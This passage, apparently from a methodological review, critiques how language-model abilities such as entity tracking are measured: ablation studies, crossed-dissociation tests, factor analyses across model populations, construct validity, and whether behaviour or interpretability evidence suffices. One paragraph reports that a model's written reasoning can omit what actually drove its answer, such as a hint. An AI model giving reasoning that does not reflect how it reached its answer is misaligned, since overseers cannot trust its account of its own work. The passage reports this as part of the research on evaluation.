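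The published scores also don't always follow from the published accuracies. Disabling contextual recall lowered accuracy on NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, from 17.9% to 12.0%. The formula gives an impact of 0.33, but the published score is 0.088. On GSM8K, the same ablation lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 73.5%, an impact of 0.049 rather than the published 0.072. The paper gives accuracies for only one other ability, quantitative reasoning, and the scores for that ability don't match either. Quantitative reasoning still ranks below contextual recall on both benchmarks, whether one uses the published scores or recalculates them from the accuracies. Comparing abilities within a benchmark is therefore safer than comparing scores across benchmarks.

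Five of the 100 scores are negative, three on LogiQA and two on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. The researchers say that disabling knowledge recall, semantic relations or quantitative reasoning raised LogiQA accuracy by one to two percentage points. They suggest that outside knowledge can lead a model away from the answer that follows from the premises. This explanation is plausible, but the published scores imply a much smaller effect. On a test with four options, a score of −0.010 is a gain of less than one percentage point, however accurate the original model was. Arbitrary damage to the model could easily produce a change of that size.

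The researchers repeated the analysis on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared the models' profiles on a scale from 0 to 1, and every comparison scored above 0.5, with a mean of 0.64. They take this as evidence of broad agreement, but unrelated profiles, each made of ten random numbers rescaled in the same way, would typically score above 0.7. The mean of 0.64 is therefore no evidence that the three models depend on the same abilities.

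### What did the ablations disable?

To check the questions, ten volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree each read 50 of them and chose the ability each question required. They chose the intended label 92.2% of the time, with accuracy for individual abilities between 74% and 100%. People can therefore recognise what the questions are supposed to test, but these results don't show which abilities a model uses to answer them.

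The same attribution problem therefore applies to the parameters. Those labelled "quantitative reasoning" are the ones that matter for answering 2,000 word problems. Answering them also requires reading the problems and choosing among four options, and the importance score doesn't separate parameters for reading from parameters for calculating. All ten sets use the four-option format, so each ablation may disable some of the same parameters.

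An example in the paper shows how hard it is to name what an ablation has damaged. In a word problem, an employee walks for five minutes in every hour at work, eight hours a day, for five days. The original model correctly answers that she walks for 200 minutes in total. An ablated model fluently explains that she works 480 minutes a day, multiplies this by five minutes of walking and then by five days, and answers 12,000 minutes. It multiplied correctly but treated "every hour" as "every minute". The error could be a failure of quantitative reasoning or a failure to interpret the sentence.

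Kim, Shim and colleagues varied the share of disabled parameters from 0.001% to 4.096% and chose the smallest share that gave what they considered a clear signal. They also tried disabling parameters in all layers, including attention. Disabling the parameters for contextual recall in this way lowered GSM8K accuracy to 10%, compared with 74% when they disabled only feed-forward parameters, and in one example the model repeated the same sums endlessly. Restricting the ablation to feed-forward layers does less damage, but that damage could still be general rather than specific to one ability.

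Two controls are missing:

- **Random ablation.** Disabling the same number of randomly chosen parameters would show how much of each drop has nothing to do with the chosen ability.
- **The ablated models' scores on the ten question sets.** Disabling quantitative reasoning should harm the quantitative questions more than the other nine sets. The researchers already had the models and the questions, so this would have been cheap.

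*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) shows why the random control matters. On one task, disabling the attention heads that seemed important lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy by 38 points. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers, lowered it by 21 points on average. Across ten random choices, the effect ranged from a gain of one point to a loss of 73, so a single random ablation would not have been a sufficient control. On another task, random ablation had no effect.

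There are also reasons to expect Benchmark Profiling to cause general damage to a model. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) explains that activations and parameters are rarely zero in normal use. Setting them to zero can put the rest of the network in a state that does not otherwise occur, which alone may lower performance. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damage to feed-forward layers makes a model's text vaguer, more formulaic and less relevant to the prompt, which would lower its score on almost any benchmark.

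General damage could also explain the even scores on MBPP, where all ten abilities have impacts between 0.092 and 0.132. One wrong symbol can make a program fail, so even slight damage would produce similar drops across all ten ablations. The researchers instead take the even scores as a sign that programming requires a broad set of skills. General damage explains the uneven scores on HumanEval less well, unless some ablations did much more damage than others.

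### Studies that looked for a crossed pattern

Other studies have tested whether disabling the parts of a model that matter for one kind of task leaves its performance on other kinds intact. The largest, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), found that it mostly does. It covered 46 tasks in four domains, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For every task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as two additions that differ in one number. They then looked for feed-forward neurons whose activity differed between the two questions and affected the answer. This method is more selective than the importance score in Benchmark Profiling, because parts of the model that only handle the question format should respond the same way to both questions.

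The researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons for one task. While the model performed a second task, they replaced those neurons' activity with their activity from the second task's alternative question. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
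| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is the crossed pattern, though the difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The size of the effects depends on the method. Replacing the neurons' activity with their activity on the alternative question pushes a model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers instead set the neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, scores fell by 6.2 points within formal reasoning, rather than 32.9, and still by only 0.7 in other domains. The pattern also weakens as more neurons are disabled. Disabling 5% of neurons in the same model lowered scores by 43 points within a domain and about 17 elsewhere.

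Reasoning may still require sentence interpretation despite the result in the first row, because the language tasks mostly test grammar and word forms, such as choosing "are" after "the keys". The analysis would also miss any neurons that interpret a sentence the same way in both versions of a question.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that how specifically disabling parts of a model affects one task depends on the size of those parts. They studied six tasks and five models with up to four billion parameters. Disabling the whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks chosen for a task lowered its score by only 0.7 points more than disabling those chosen for other tasks. For individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. With another method of choosing the parts, the differences were 5.4 and 26.8 points, respectively.

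The important neurons were specific to a task but varied greatly between its questions. In the median case, only 3.9% of the important neurons for a question were also important for at least half of the task's questions. The figure for heads and blocks was 88.6%, but these larger parts were not specific to a task. There may therefore be no fixed set of parts that one could call a model's tracking ability.

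Hanna and colleagues compared five grammar and vocabulary tasks with five tasks that require other abilities, and included a version of the boxes task without any operations. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that reproduced most of a model's performance. The sets for two language tasks overlapped only slightly more than the sets for a language task and another kind of task (medians of 0.15 and 0.11, where 1 means identical sets). The two kinds of task separated more clearly when they tested each set on other tasks, because the connections for one language task worked better on other language tasks than on the rest.

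*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a double dissociation. It disabled attention heads to make models answer like patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and found that many of the same heads were involved in both impairments. Disabling heads chosen on one storytelling or description task also rarely produced the same impairment on another.

None of these studies compared interpreting a change with carrying it out.

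### A crossed test for tracking and interpretation

Such a test would need two ablations and two sets of questions. The ordinary boxes task can't be one of the sets, because a model has to interpret the task's sentences before it can update anything. Disabling interpretation would therefore lower both scores even if the two abilities were completely separate.

The interpretation questions should therefore involve no updating, and the updating questions should involve almost no interpretation. For example, a pair of interpretation questions could use the instructions "Move the ring that touches the cup" and "Move the cup that touches the ring", each followed by the question of which object should move. Both instructions contain the same words, so the answer depends on how the words combine.

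For updating, the key starts in Box 1, and the text uses the arrow notation suggested earlier. One version reads "key: 1 → 2, all: 2 → 3", where "all" means everything in the box, and the key ends up in Box 3. The other version reverses the two operations, and the key ends up in Box 2. In both versions, the only operation that names the key moves it to Box 2, so the last-mention rule gives the wrong answer for the first version.

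Researchers would use some pairs to find the parts of the model that matter for each ability, and others for testing. They should look at attention heads as well as feed-forward neurons. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) traces updates in the boxes task to a small group of attention heads. An ablation limited to feed-forward layers, like the one in Benchmark Profiling, would leave those heads intact.

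With invented scores, the crossed pattern would look like this:

| Parts disabled | Interpretation questions | Updating questions | Ordinary boxes items, one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Interpretation | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Updating | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Same number at random | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Each score in the last column is the product of the other two scores in its row, as it would be if the ordinary task required both abilities and nothing else. If the ordinary score hardly fell when updating was disabled, the model would probably be solving those items in another way, perhaps by finding each object's last mention. If both ablations lowered all three scores by similar amounts, the ablations would have caused general damage or disabled something that both abilities share.

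The random row would need many repetitions, and a wider set of control tasks would help. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) checks its interventions on tasks from word recall to multiplication, and also measures how much they change the model's predictions on ordinary text. Researchers should also repeat the test with other wordings and notations, because if the updating parts mattered only for arrows, they would be parts for reading arrows.

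A clear crossed pattern would show that one model has at least partly separate mechanisms for the two abilities and uses both on the boxes task. It would not explain why a model trained on extra code scores higher than its predecessor. To investigate that, researchers could copy the activity of each set of parts from the stronger model into the weaker one and see which set raises the weaker model's score more. Prakash and colleagues did this kind of copying with Llama 7B and its arithmetic-trained version.

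## Separating abilities by comparing many models

Ablation disables parts of one model. Psychologists can't do this to healthy people, so they give many people many tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. Researchers can do the same with language models. If the boxes task and a text version of the shell game both measure entity tracking, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Scores on these two tasks should be less closely related to scores on tests of something else, such as arithmetic.

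A test has *convergent validity* if it correlates with other tests of the same capacity, and *discriminant validity* if it correlates less with tests of different capacities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces both ideas to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account of construct validity. If a mathematics benchmark correlates no better with another mathematics benchmark than with a history trivia benchmark, we have little reason to credit models with a mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

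Comparing many models could in principle separate c and t, the chances of interpreting an operation correctly and of updating correctly. Taking logarithms turns their product into a sum:

log(accuracy) = log c + log t

Scores on a test of interpretation alone would vary only with interpretation ability, c. If c and tracking ability, t, vary separately from model to model, the differences in boxes scores that the interpretation test doesn't predict must come from t or from some other demand of the task. If models that interpret text better always track entities better too, the comparison can't separate the two abilities.

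### The factor model and its rotations

Psychologists usually describe such patterns with the factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's test scores, f is the model's level on each of a few unobserved abilities, called factors, and e is the part of each score that is specific to that test, such as the effect of an awkward answer format. L is a table of *loadings*, which are how strongly each test depends on each factor. Researchers observe only x and must estimate the rest.

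The table gives invented loadings for three tests from a larger set. It describes the same tests in two ways, each with two uncorrelated factors.

| Test | Tracking | Interpretation | General ability | Tracking rather than interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Shell games in text | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Sentence meaning | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | −0.49 |

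The correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. For boxes and shell games, the tracking and interpretation columns give 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.53. The other two columns give 0.78 × 0.64 + 0.07 × 0.49, which is also 0.53. The other correlations also match, so no amount of data on these tests could show which description is correct. Yet in the first description the boxes task draws on two abilities, while in the second it draws almost entirely on one.

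Rotating the factors and adjusting the loadings to match leaves the fit unchanged, because Lf = (LR)(R⁻¹f) for any rotation R. In an *exploratory* analysis, which estimates all the loadings freely, the researcher picks a rotation, usually one that gives each test a high loading on few factors. This makes the factors easier to name but is not evidence that they exist. In a *confirmatory* analysis, the researcher fixes some loadings at zero beforehand, for instance by assuming that shell games in text need no compositional interpretation. These constraints can rule out other rotations, and they can be rejected if they fit the data poorly, but the researcher still has to justify them.

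Factor analysis also detects only abilities that vary between the models in the sample. If every model interpreted box sentences perfectly, interpretation would not appear as a factor, even though every model would need it for every answer. The method can therefore help explain why one model scores higher than another, but it is much less useful for explaining why a particular model succeeds.

### What the population studies found

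In an early exploratory study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers settled on three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together, these factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores.

The sample was very small for this method, and the factor model fit poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The factors' names are also a matter of judgement. One of the researchers had labelled a test of detecting toxic comments as comprehension, but it loaded 0.83 on reasoning and 0.11 on comprehension. bAbI, the toy test of state tracking mentioned earlier, loaded 0.44 on comprehension, 0.35 on language modelling and 0.40 on reasoning, so these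 factors are very little help in identifying what it measures.

Ilić and Gignac tried a confirmatory analysis in 2024. As Kearns describes it, they reduced 3,862 models on a public leaderboard to 591 by removing near-duplicates, then assigned the tests to abilities from a theory of human intelligence. They could not get an acceptable fit with those abilities, but they did with a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variation, and a narrower factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

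These benchmarks clearly have convergent validity, but very little discriminant validity. This may be because language models have one broad ability. It may also be because some models are larger and better trained than others, which raises all their scores even if the scores depend on different abilities.

### Why size makes almost everything correlate

Suppose tests A and B share no ability, but each correlates 0.8 with how much effort and money went into a model. If nothing else links them, they will correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other.

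The usual remedy is to compute the correlation that remains after allowing for size S:

(r_AB − r_AS × r_BS) / √((1 − r_AS²)(1 − r_BS²))

With a perfect measure of effort, this gives (0.64 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0, which is correct. But researchers often know only the number of parameters, which leaves out the amount and quality of the training data. If the number of parameters has a correlation of only 0.6 with each test, the formula gives (0.64 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.44, so two tests that have no ability in common still appear to be solidly linked.

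Kearns found similar figures in the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning questions. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after allowing for the number of parameters. The remaining correlation could reflect shared abilities, but the invented example shows that it need not.

The thesis then proposes a model in which size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores along an S-shaped curve. The curve is realistic because scores level off near chance and near 100%. In an ordinary factor analysis of the same data, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve, rather than size, seems to have split up the dominant factor.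 The three factors in the new model also still rise with size, although Kearns presents the dominant factor as a stand-in for size, which the new model removes.

One of the 19 tasks, Tracking shuffled objects, tests tracking by describing people who repeatedly swap things in pairs. In the ordinary analysis it loaded most heavily on the second factor, along with some other hard tasks. That factor could represent an ability these tasks share, but hard tasks can also group together because only the strongest models score above chance on any of them.

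Better evidence comes from Kearns's attempt to predict the top fifth of the scores on each task from the lower four fifths. For Tracking shuffled objects, the prediction error was 3.31 using model size alone and 1.21 using factors estimated from the other 18 tasks. Scores on those tasks therefore contain information about tracking scores that size doesn't. Averaged over all tasks, the new factors did not predict significantly better than simpler summaries of the scores. Kearns also states that the statistical model does not support causal inference, even though it is based on the idea that size is a cause of ability.

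*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) separates the scores on the same leaderboard into components, starting with the one that explains the most variation. The best attainable level of the first component rises clearly with the computing power used in training, while the levels for the next two are almost flat. Developers can evidently increase whatever the first component represents by using more computing power, so it is a poor basis for distinguishing one ability from another.

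### Do cognitive groupings predict anything?

General benchmarks mix many demands, so it isn't surprising that they fail to separate abilities. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 13 tests that psychologists had designed for particular abilities, adapted them to text, and gave them to 54 open models from 23 families. The tests fell into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning. If these groups correspond to abilities in the models, a model's scores on two working memory tests should help predict its score on a third.

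The researchers left out one family of models at a time and predicted its scores. They first used a general component calculated from the other 12 tests, then added the average of the tests in the same group. Adding the group average reduced the prediction error by 3%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%, so the gain could easily be due to chance. They also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tests into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% did at least as well as the psychologists' groups.

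To check whether the method would have detected real groups, the researchers simulated models whose abilities were grouped about as strongly as those of 345 people who had taken five of the tests. In 97 of 100 simulations, at most 5% of the random divisions matched the true one. The comparison with random groups therefore seems sensitive enough to detect grouping as strong as that found in people. As Hou and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the groups are equivalent to random ones, since a weaker grouping could still exist.

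The result also doesn't show that models lack a working memory. The text of each memory test stayed in the models' input throughout, so these tests may not have measured memory. On the n-back task, 16 of the 54 models gave almost the same answer every time. When tests of one supposed ability fail to correlate, models may lack the ability, or the tests may not measure it.

Even here, model size had a large effect. The general component had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. It accounted for 39% of the variation before the researchers controlled for size and 27% after.

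### The base model as a confounder

Most models on public leaderboards are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, and this shared origin can also make scores on different tests correlate. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B scores 29% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 36% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, while Llama-3-8B scores 5% and 12%. If the collection includes hundreds of fine-tuned versions of each, mathematics and instruction-following scores will correlate across it even if improving one ability never improves the other.

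Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, dealt with this by analysing the descendants of each base model separately. They then looked for one causal structure that fitted every group. They found three factors in a chain, where general ability affects instruction following and instruction following affects mathematics. The causal reading needs several assumptions:

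- Every benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few abilities, with the same weights whatever the base model.
- Abilities influence one another without loops and in the same order for every base model, although the strength of the influence may differ.
- Apart from these influences, each ability varies for reasons of its own, independent of what makes the others vary.
- These independent variations don't follow a bell curve, and the base models differ enough for the method to tell possible structures apart.

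Independence is the hardest assumption to believe. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a mixture of mathematics problems and general instructions raises both abilities at once, without either causing the other. The researchers started with the eight most common base models, set aside three whose scores followed a different pattern, and then dropped a fourth to get the lowest value on an index of how far the data depart from independence. The index was low for the four remaining models, and the findings apply only to those four.

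Even if every assumption holds, part of the rotation problem remains, because the data can't be used to distinguish a factor from a mixture of that factor with factors earlier in the chain. The researchers chose the mixture that best matched a single benchmark, which is partly why one factor looks so much like instruction following.

They also tested the link between instruction following and mathematics with an experiment, training models on about 500 examples from IFEval.

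| Model | Instruction following | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 |

Only the Qwen models improved at mathematics. Gemma was not among the four base models in the causal analysis, but Llama-3-8B was, and its instruction following improved much more than that of either Qwen model. Its mathematical ability may have been too weak for better instruction following to help. The training examples came from IFEval itself, so some of the rise in IFEval scores may reflect practice on that test.

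The researchers repeated the analysis with two more base models, as described in a blog post with the same title (2025). The factor for general ability then became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following, which undermines the first link in the chain. The link to mathematics was more stable. Although the causal structure is uncertain, the experiment with the Qwen models supports a modest conclusion relevant to any benchmark, that a mathematics score can rise because a model got better at following instructions.

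### A theory of which tests belong together

Correlations alone can't show which tests ought to go together. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers need to decide this before they build a benchmark. A *nomological network*, another idea from Cronbach and Meehl, is a theory of how capacities relate to one another and to tests. On this view, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its expected links to other parts of the network, such as working memory and tasks like continuing a number sequence.

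Freiesleben compares this account of validity with two others. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the capacity exists and causes the differences in scores, which Freiesleben considers too strong a commitment for language models. On Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's account, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben objects that this gives researchers little help in working out what the capacity is. A network avoids both problems and is easier to build for models than for people, because one model can take any number of tests.

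Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capacities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. Readers understand words like "reasoning" from their experience of people, so a network based on people keeps the technical meaning close to the ordinary one. Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models might turn out differently. Ilić and Gignac's failure to fit human abilities and the result with the 13 psychological tests both suggest that it will.

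The proposal cannot settle Kim and Schuster's question of whether tracking *causes* high scores, because a set of correlations can match a theory perfectly even when something else causes the scores. A network is still useful because it commits researchers to predictions that can fail.

Few benchmarks come with this kind of evidence. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 61% treated what they measured as having several parts. Only 35% compared their results with those of a benchmark for something similar, the minimum needed for convergent validity, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. About 40% reused material from existing benchmarks, and shared questions alone will make two tests correlate.

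### What should correlate with entity tracking?

A small network for entity tracking could use tests already described. The predictions below are for models of similar size.

| Tests | Expected correlation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes with unnamed contents, and shell games in text | High | Both need updating but share little wording |
| Boxes with unnamed contents, and the control question about which objects left a box | Lower | Both use similar sentences, but the control needs little updating |
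| Shell games in text, and COGS | Low | They share neither updating nor wording |
| Basic boxes, and repeating an earlier list | Possibly high | Good retrieval is enough for the last-mention rule |

Kim and Schuster feared that models' scores on the boxes task differ mostly because the models differ in compositional interpretation. If so, boxes scores should correlate at least as strongly with scores on COGS and the control question as with scores on shell games. If the differences come mostly from tracking, boxes scores should correlate more strongly with shell games than with the other two.

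Comparing models would mislead if the tests shared a shortcut. Scores on the basic boxes task and the stories about tidying a room would probably correlate well, but the last-mention rule solves both, so the correlation might only reflect skill at looking things up. A shared answer format can also make scores correlate, so each ability needs at least two tests in different formats, such as writing an answer and choosing between continuations. If scores correlated between tests with the same format instead of tests of the same ability, the tests would mostly be measuring how well models handle the format.

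The choice of models matters as much as the choice of tests. If the sample ran from tiny models to the best of 2026, scores on all the tests would correlate, and models with nearly perfect scores on every test would not show how the abilities differ. Controlling for parameter count only partly solves this, because it leaves in any differences that parameter count doesn't measure and may remove real differences in tracking that larger models owe to their size. Models of the same size with different training, like those that Vaira and colleagues compared, are more informative.

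Researchers could start without running any new models, because the leaderboard's detailed results are public. BIG-Bench Hard includes Navigate, which asks whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point, and a task on recognising sarcasm. Among fine-tuned versions of a single base model, scores on Tracking shuffled objects should correlate more strongly with scores on Navigate than with scores on the sarcasm task. Both comparison tasks offer two possible answers, so answer format would not explain the difference.

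## The dispute over whether behaviour can be enough

A comparison of many models still uses only inputs and outputs. Some writers argue that no amount of such evidence can show how a model reaches its answers. Others think behaviour is the best evidence we have, and that the methods for looking inside models are too unreliable to take its place.

### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses intelligently by looking up its replies in a database of every possible exchange. It only has to find what the other person typed and return the matching string. A machine passes the Turing test if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. Block's machine would pass without doing any reasoning, so he offered it as a counterexample to the test, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

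*Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) turns this into a general argument that any output could have come from different mechanisms. Some of them would justify crediting the system with an ability, while others, such as recalling a memorised answer, would not. A test shows the output but not which mechanism produced it. Konigsberg concludes that better benchmarks can't solve this problem, because they too reveal only outputs.

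This is correct for any finite set of answers, but a lookup table quickly becomes an implausible explanation as the number of possible inputs grows. Suppose each of the seven boxes in Kim and Schuster's task starts with two objects from the list of 100. The opening description can then take 100 × 99 × … × 87 forms, or about 4 × 10²⁷, even before any objects are moved. A table with a trillion entries would contain a randomly generated description about once in four quadrillion tries. Millière and Buckner add that language models demonstrably produce text that was not in their training data, and that they can memorise only a limited amount.

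So even one correct answer to a new random item is very unlikely to come from a stored copy of that item. But the size of the table doesn't rule out a short rule such as the last-mention rule, which needs no table and gets every basic item right. Only items on which that rule fails, such as those that move unnamed contents, can rule it out.

### What counts as behaviour?

Konigsberg's main example is a test of arithmetic word problems. When researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each problem, some models' scores fell by more than 20 percentage points. Konigsberg says the researchers had to leave the behavioural framework to discover this, but they only changed the input and read the output.

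The psychology that Konigsberg holds up as an example to follow also relies on behavioural evidence. In 1971 Shepard and Metzler measured how long people took to decide whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. Response times rose by about a second for every 60 degrees between the drawings, which suggested that people were rotating one of the objects in their minds. Konigsberg also proposes a test for models that needs only their inputs and outputs. Some problems have familiar structure and new content, and others have new structure and familiar content. A model that reasons should do better on the first kind, and a model that memorises should do better on the second.

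Konigsberg's argument therefore seems to be aimed at the habit of looking only at how many answers are right, and it is convincing against that habit. Konigsberg's own examples are good evidence that behaviour can reveal something about process, and the argument doesn't rule this out. Some mechanisms might still give the same outputs for every input, and then only evidence from inside the model could tell them apart.

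Konigsberg's warning about written reasoning is more useful here. A model's reasoning is also output, and it may not show how the model reached its answer. In some experiments, a hint changed the answer but never appeared in the reasoning. In others, cutting the reasoning short or corrupting it often left the answer unchanged. So a model may list the contents of every box after each operation without using the list to answer. Researchers could check by altering one entry and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

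### Matching human choices

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) criticise a related inference, from human-like results to human-like mechanisms, which they call the ascription fallacy. Their main target is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that a model trained to match human choices will naturally match them, whatever mechanism it uses.

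They also gave information about one of the decision tasks to other language models that lacked Centaur's special training. They report that these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and that some of the differences were not statistically significant. This shows that a good fit doesn't depend on Centaur's training. Because the comparison is itself behavioural, however, it can't show that either kind of model lacks the process that people use.

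Their LAPITHS framework therefore also scores a model's structure. By default, half of the overall score depends on how many of the mechanisms proposed by theories of human cognition the model contains, so a model with perfect marks for performance and generality but none of those mechanisms would score about 0.5 out of 1. This is reasonable for the framework's purpose, which is choosing a model of the human mind. It would be a poor way to decide whether a model can track entities, because a model might do so reliably by a method no person uses.

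### Putting behaviour first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue for the opposite priority when discussing whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Researchers have looked for beliefs with probes that separate true statements from false ones, but one such probe, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Even a reliable probe might not have found beliefs. A lawyer can act on the assumption that a client is innocent without believing it, and a model might have similar working assumptions. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable, while working assumptions change with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede think the way to tell them apart is to vary the circumstances and watch what the system does.

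They want researchers to use severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability. The basic boxes task is not severe, because a system can pass it by following the last-mention rule. A more severe item has two pills, one of which is removed, and asks about the other. But researchers wrote the pill items after looking inside the models and finding that a removal from one box also affected the others. Kim and Schuster had designed five variants of the task without looking inside a model, and none included two identical objects. In this case, internal evidence led to a better behavioural test.

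Friedman and Duede think that work on internal mechanisms is worth pursuing, but they deny that it provides most of the explanation. They also accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they welcome the caution this imposes. This problem is bigger than they allow, because people use models on texts that nobody has tested, and we need some idea of how the model gets its answers to predict what will happen there.

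### When several explanations fit the same network

Critics who call internal methods fragile have good technical support. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how activation patching can lead researchers to the wrong part of a model when they patch only one direction in its activations.

An invented case with two numbers shows how this happens. The first number is 1 if the question is about Box 1 and 0 otherwise, but no later part of the model uses it. Later parts do use the second number, but it is always 0 in normal use, so neither number helps produce the answer. Suppose a researcher patches the direction halfway between the two numbers' axes, from a text with activations (1, 0) into one with (0, 0). The activations become (0.5, 0.5). Because the second number is no longer 0, the answer may change, and the direction looks like the place where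 the model stores the box number.

Patching only the second number reveals the mistake, because that number is 0 in both texts and nothing changes. In experiments by Makelov and colleagues, patching only the part that later components read likewise removed the effect. They are cautious about the word "illusion", because it is not clear that explanations based on whole components should always take precedence over those based on directions. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) responds to their paper.

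Erasure has a similar weakness. Erasing the halfway direction from (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5), which again disturbs the number that later parts use. Erasure alone would therefore be doubtful evidence that CodeLlama-13B marks removed objects. The evidence is stronger because the model also failed on new kinds of item, as the explanation predicted.

Two rival explanations can also both pass every check. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested two candidate algorithms on small trained networks and found perfect implementations of both in the same network, each in several places. Each set of components that reproduced the network's behaviour also had several valid interpretations.

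In causal abstraction, researchers match a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm, then check that changing the activations has the same effect on the output as changing the matching variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In the boxes task, the same model might therefore match both an algorithm that updates every box while reading and one that gathers the facts at the end.

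Researchers usually allow only linear matchings, which blocks the trivial result. But this assumes that models store information linearly, and the match can be no more trustworthy than that assumption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the limits of internal methods as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". That may be true of some limits, such as the difficulty of explaining long outputs, but better tools won't remove the need for an assumption about how models store information.

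None of this favours behavioural evidence over internal evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that many explanations can fit the same inputs and outputs equally well and still disagree widely on new data. This suggests testing the model on an input for which two explanations predict different answers.

### Strong and weak evidence

Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues against the rule that behaviour is evidence of an ability only if we already know that the system has some relevant internal feature. Rushing shows that the rule has an absurd consequence, although it looks like sensible caution because people readily see minds in machines.

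Suppose the relevant feature is an internal record of the boxes, and consider these invented probabilities that a model tracks entities.

| | Model passes the test | Model fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| It has a record | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| It has no record | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Passing raises the probability in both rows. According to the rule, however, the probability must be the same after a pass as after a failure when we don't know whether the model has a record. If it is 0.4, then 20% of the models that pass and 60% of those that fail must have a record, so passing would be evidence against having one. Rushing says that, by the same logic, a bin becomes more likely to understand symbols when it fails to answer our questions.

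Rushing also rejects a milder rule, that behaviour is very weak evidence until we know more about the system, but the argument against it is less convincing. The proof shows that if passing is weak evidence overall, and does make a record more likely, then it must be weak evidence either in models with a record or in models without one. A sceptic can accept this and coherently hold that passing is strong evidence in the few models that have a record and almost no evidence in the rest.

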